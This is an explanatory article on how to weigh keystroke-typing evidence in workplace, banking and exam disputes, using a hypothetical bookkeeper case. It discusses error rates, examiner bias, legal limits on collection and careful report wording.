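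The case manager can strengthen the fifth step by adding reference typing samples from a few people who were certainly elsewhere that evening. If the message matches one of them, the examiner knows the system has made a false match. Whoever wrote the message may have typed in a common rhythm, in which case a match to the bookkeeper is also weaker evidence.

For the sixth step, suppose the message lies at distances of 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9 from the bookkeeper's five references, and the threshold for a match is an average of 1.03. The average is 1.0, so she matches. Without the closest reference, the average rises to 1.05 and she no longer matches. The case manager should then check who typed that reference. If a colleague typed it in a session she had left open, she may have matched only because the same colleague typed the message.

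### Why the examiner should not know the story

Software makes the comparison less dependent on opinion, but people still decide which pauses to discard and which characters to treat as pasted. Some examiners also combine a program's output with other considerations to reach a personal judgement. Morrison calls this practice pernicious because the technology can give a false impression of scientific validity. He adds that cognitive bias is subconscious, so an examiner cannot overcome it by willpower.

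Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested this kind of bias on 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. The examiners all examined the same case, but some also received background information hinting at guilt or innocence. The Justice Gap reports that those with hints of innocence recorded the fewest observations, while those with weak hints of guilt recorded significantly more. Agreement between examiners was low. The experiment measured what they noticed, so it does not show how often bias would lead them to accuse the wrong person.

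The effect also occurs outside computing. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

A similarity score can also bias the people who read it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 laypeople to compare a picture of a robber with three similar-looking people. The researchers randomly labelled each face with a computer score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. The scores did not affect whom they picked as the robber, but in a second task they most often picked the person to whom the researchers had randomly assigned a record of similar crimes.

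These participants resemble the manager who receives a keystroke report more than the examiner who writes it. A manager who has read "98% similar" may be more likely to think a blurred camera image shows the bookkeeper. Someone who doesn't know the keystroke result should therefore review the footage.

Examiners do need some facts about the case. According to *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a fact is relevant if it changes the probability of the observed evidence under either explanation. A bandaged wrist or a seven-week gap between samples is relevant because it affects how alike two samples should look. The bookkeeper's quarrel with the manager only affects how likely she was to send the message, so the examiner should not hear about it. Request forms often include irrelevant facts like this. *Biased and Biasing* reports that more than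 40% of formal requests for a fingerprint examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

A colleague's grudge is harder to classify because it can change that colleague's weight in a combined likelihood ratio. The examiner can avoid the problem by reporting a separate ratio for each colleague. In the earlier example, the colleague who types much like the bookkeeper would match 20% of the time and the others 0.5%, so a match at the 1% threshold has a ratio of 4.4 against that colleague and 176 against each of the others. The court can then take the grudge into account without the examiner needing to know about it.

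### Evidence of who was there

Records of someone's presence at a computer can be more informative than their typing, but they need the same scrutiny. Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 21 Oct 2026* (2026) reports that the system log on Apple's Mac computers shows the entry "password is CORRECT" after a fingerprint unlock as well as after a typed password. An examiner who took the entry literally might conclude that anyone who knew the password could have unlocked the computer, when someone had used an enrolled finger. Another entry records unlocking but does not appear every time, so its absence does not show that the computer stayed locked.

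Even a fingerprint unlock shows only who opened the session. At the front desk, the session may have stayed open after the bookkeeper left, so door and camera records matter more.

The investigator also has to compare the clocks. Suppose the key log puts the message at 6:28 pm and the door record shows the bookkeeper leaving at 6:31. If the door clock is five minutes fast, she actually left at 6:26, before anyone typed the message. Door records can also mislead when people share passes or follow each other through.

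### Typing data in disputed payments

Banks use typing behaviour mainly to stop fraud as it happens. The British bank NatWest began using a system from the security company BioCatch with some business customers at the start of 2016. According to Biometric Update's *Behavioural biometrics technology helps UK bank combat fraud*, the system recorded more than 500 features of behaviour to build a "unique user profile". BioCatch called the trial successful, but its announcement, as reported, gave no error rate. The missing error rate may be tolerable for a bank that only wants to decide which payments to check, since a false alarm usually leads to no more than a phone call.

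When a customer disputes a payment, the bank may refuse a refund if it thinks the customer authorised it. No published decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service appears to rely on typing rhythm. In *DRN-5840751*, a NatWest customer denied making payments of £5,408.55. The ombudsman decided she had probably authorised them, because they came from her usual phone and a familiar internet address and resembled her earlier gambling payments. She had also logged in regularly during that period. The decision doesn't mention typing behaviour or error rates.

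The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6184585* explains that British payment rules separate authentication, the technical check, from authorisation, which requires the customer's consent. In *DRN-5798543*, the ombudsman said that a bank could not treat the use of online banking as conclusive proof of authorisation.

The Financial Ombudsman Service reached different outcomes in two cases about biometrics on customers' own phones. A Monzo customer lost in *DRN-6200669*, where the use of his device and biometrics counted against him. In *DRN-4833514*, a man said that people he had met used his phone to send £800 and got it to scan his face without his realising. The ombudsman called the case finely balanced but believed him, partly because the payee's story was unconvincing and she had moved the money on very quickly.

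A typing match might help show that the customer entered the payment details, but like a face scan, it would not rule out that a fraudster was giving the customer instructions over the phone.

The absence of an alert can also be weak evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5644234*, Santander argued that it had detected no remote access and that the customer had used the same internet address on 103 other days. The ombudsman accepted this as showing authorisation, although the decision gives no figure for how often the bank's software misses remote access. Santander still had to refund £5,800 under a code that protected scam victims.

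### When a non-match is the accusation

Online exams reverse the usual roles of the two errors. The suspicion is that someone else sat the exam, so a non-match incriminates the student and a false non-match harms an honest one. The online course company Coursera introduced a check of this kind in 2013. Students typed a short phrase when they submitted work, and Coursera compared their typing with an earlier sample to infer whether the person who enrolled had also submitted the work.

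Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam and ten send a stand-in. A system with Type2Branch's error rates, set to a 1% false match rate, would flag almost all the stand-ins but also about 118 honest students, so only 8% of the flagged students would have cheated. At a 10% false match rate, it would flag nine stand-ins and five honest students. The looser threshold is much fairer here, but it would be far too loose for accusing the bookkeeper.

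Longer exam answers might reduce these errors, while an injured hand or a new keyboard would increase them. Commercial exam services seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. Mondal and Bours did report accuracy in their academic study, and even their best method named the wrong student about one time in ten. A university should treat a non-match as a reason to check identity documents or talk to the student about the answers.

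### Collecting typing lawfully

An employer that lawfully keeps a key log for security does not automatically have the right to use it to identify a typist. Under European and British data protection law, biometric data include behavioural characteristics processed to identify a person. Using them for that purpose requires a specific legal ground, and consent is a doubtful ground because an employee may find it difficult to refuse.

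American law varies by state. California's privacy statute includes keystroke patterns and rhythms in its definition of biometric information. Illinois's biometric law, which lets people sue companies directly, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but does not list typing. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

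Collecting keystroke data unlawfully can ruin an otherwise good case. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keylogger data against a dismissed web developer because the employer had installed the software without a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty.

A New Zealand customer objected when his bank made behavioural monitoring a condition of online banking. The country's banking ombudsman left the matter to the privacy regulator, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Privacy Commissioner better placed to consider behavioural biometrics complaint* (2026). In Australia, Commonwealth Bank used face log-in records to investigate payments that one of its employees had disputed. Biometric Update's *Australian bank taps facial authentication data to challenge disputed transactions* reports that the records came up in the employee's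 unfair dismissal case. People who accept such checks as protection may not expect the records to contribute to their dismissal.

Police usually need a warrant to install a keylogger, and recording messages as they travel may require a stricter wiretap order. In *United States v. Scarfo* (2001), a federal court accepted keylogger evidence that the FBI had collected under a search warrant. The FBI had set the keylogger not to record while the computer's modem was in use, to avoid intercepting communications. A log collected that way might not include a disputed e-mail typed while the computer was online.

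American police can generally compel a suspect to give a handwriting sample, because the Supreme Court held in *Gilbert v. California* (1967) that handwriting is a physical characteristic the Fifth Amendment does not protect. The same reasoning might extend to typing a suspect copies from a set text. It fits text the suspect composes less well, because the choice of words reveals the suspect's thoughts. But composed text is the better comparison for a message like the accusation. An investigator could avoid this problem by lawfully obtaining typing recorded during the suspect's ordinary work before the dispute.

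### What to write in the report

Suppose a laboratory has tested its software on messages of similar length from people who shared computers. The software correctly matched 210 of 300 same-person pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 300 different-person pairs. The likelihood ratio for a match is 0.70/0.01, or 70. But with three errors in 300, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, which would reduce the ratio to about 27. The table shows how an expert could report each result.

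| Result | Wording the tests support | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | "In our tests, a match was about 70 times as probable if the reference typist had typed the message as if a colleague had. Because the test was small, the true figure could be as low as 27. The tests included no forgeries. This result does not give the probability that she typed the message." | "Keystroke analysis identified the bookkeeper as the author." |
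| Non-match | "In our tests, a non-match was about 3.3 times as probable if someone else had typed the message. The method failed to match 30% of genuine typists, so this is limited support for her denial." | "The analysis excludes the bookkeeper." |
| Inconclusive | "The message has 45 usable keystrokes, and our tests cover messages of 150 or more. We therefore made no comparison. This supports neither side." | "The bookkeeper could not be excluded." |

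The last overstatement is literally true but sounds incriminating, and it would be just as true of everyone else in the office. "Consistent with the bookkeeper's typing" has the same fault.

When a valid comparison gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, the expert should report that the typing is about equally probable under either explanation, rather than call the result "inconclusive". Whatever the result, the report should name the software version, state how many keystrokes the examiner used and list every comparison made, including those with the other four colleagues.

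### When not to run the comparison

The investigator should not commission a comparison if:

- the log has no reliable time for each key event, or nobody may lawfully use it
- the message has fewer typed characters than the laboratory's tests covered
- the laboratory has no test data for a similar task, keyboard and gap in time
- comparable reference samples exist for the suspect but not for the other people who could have typed the message
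- everyone agrees who typed the message and disputes only who composed or ordered it

Clear camera footage of the typist may also make the comparison unnecessary. Otherwise, the employer should write down before the comparison what it would do after a match and after a non-match. If the employer would dismiss the bookkeeper after a match but ignore a non-match, the comparison can only hurt her, and the examiner should refuse to run it.
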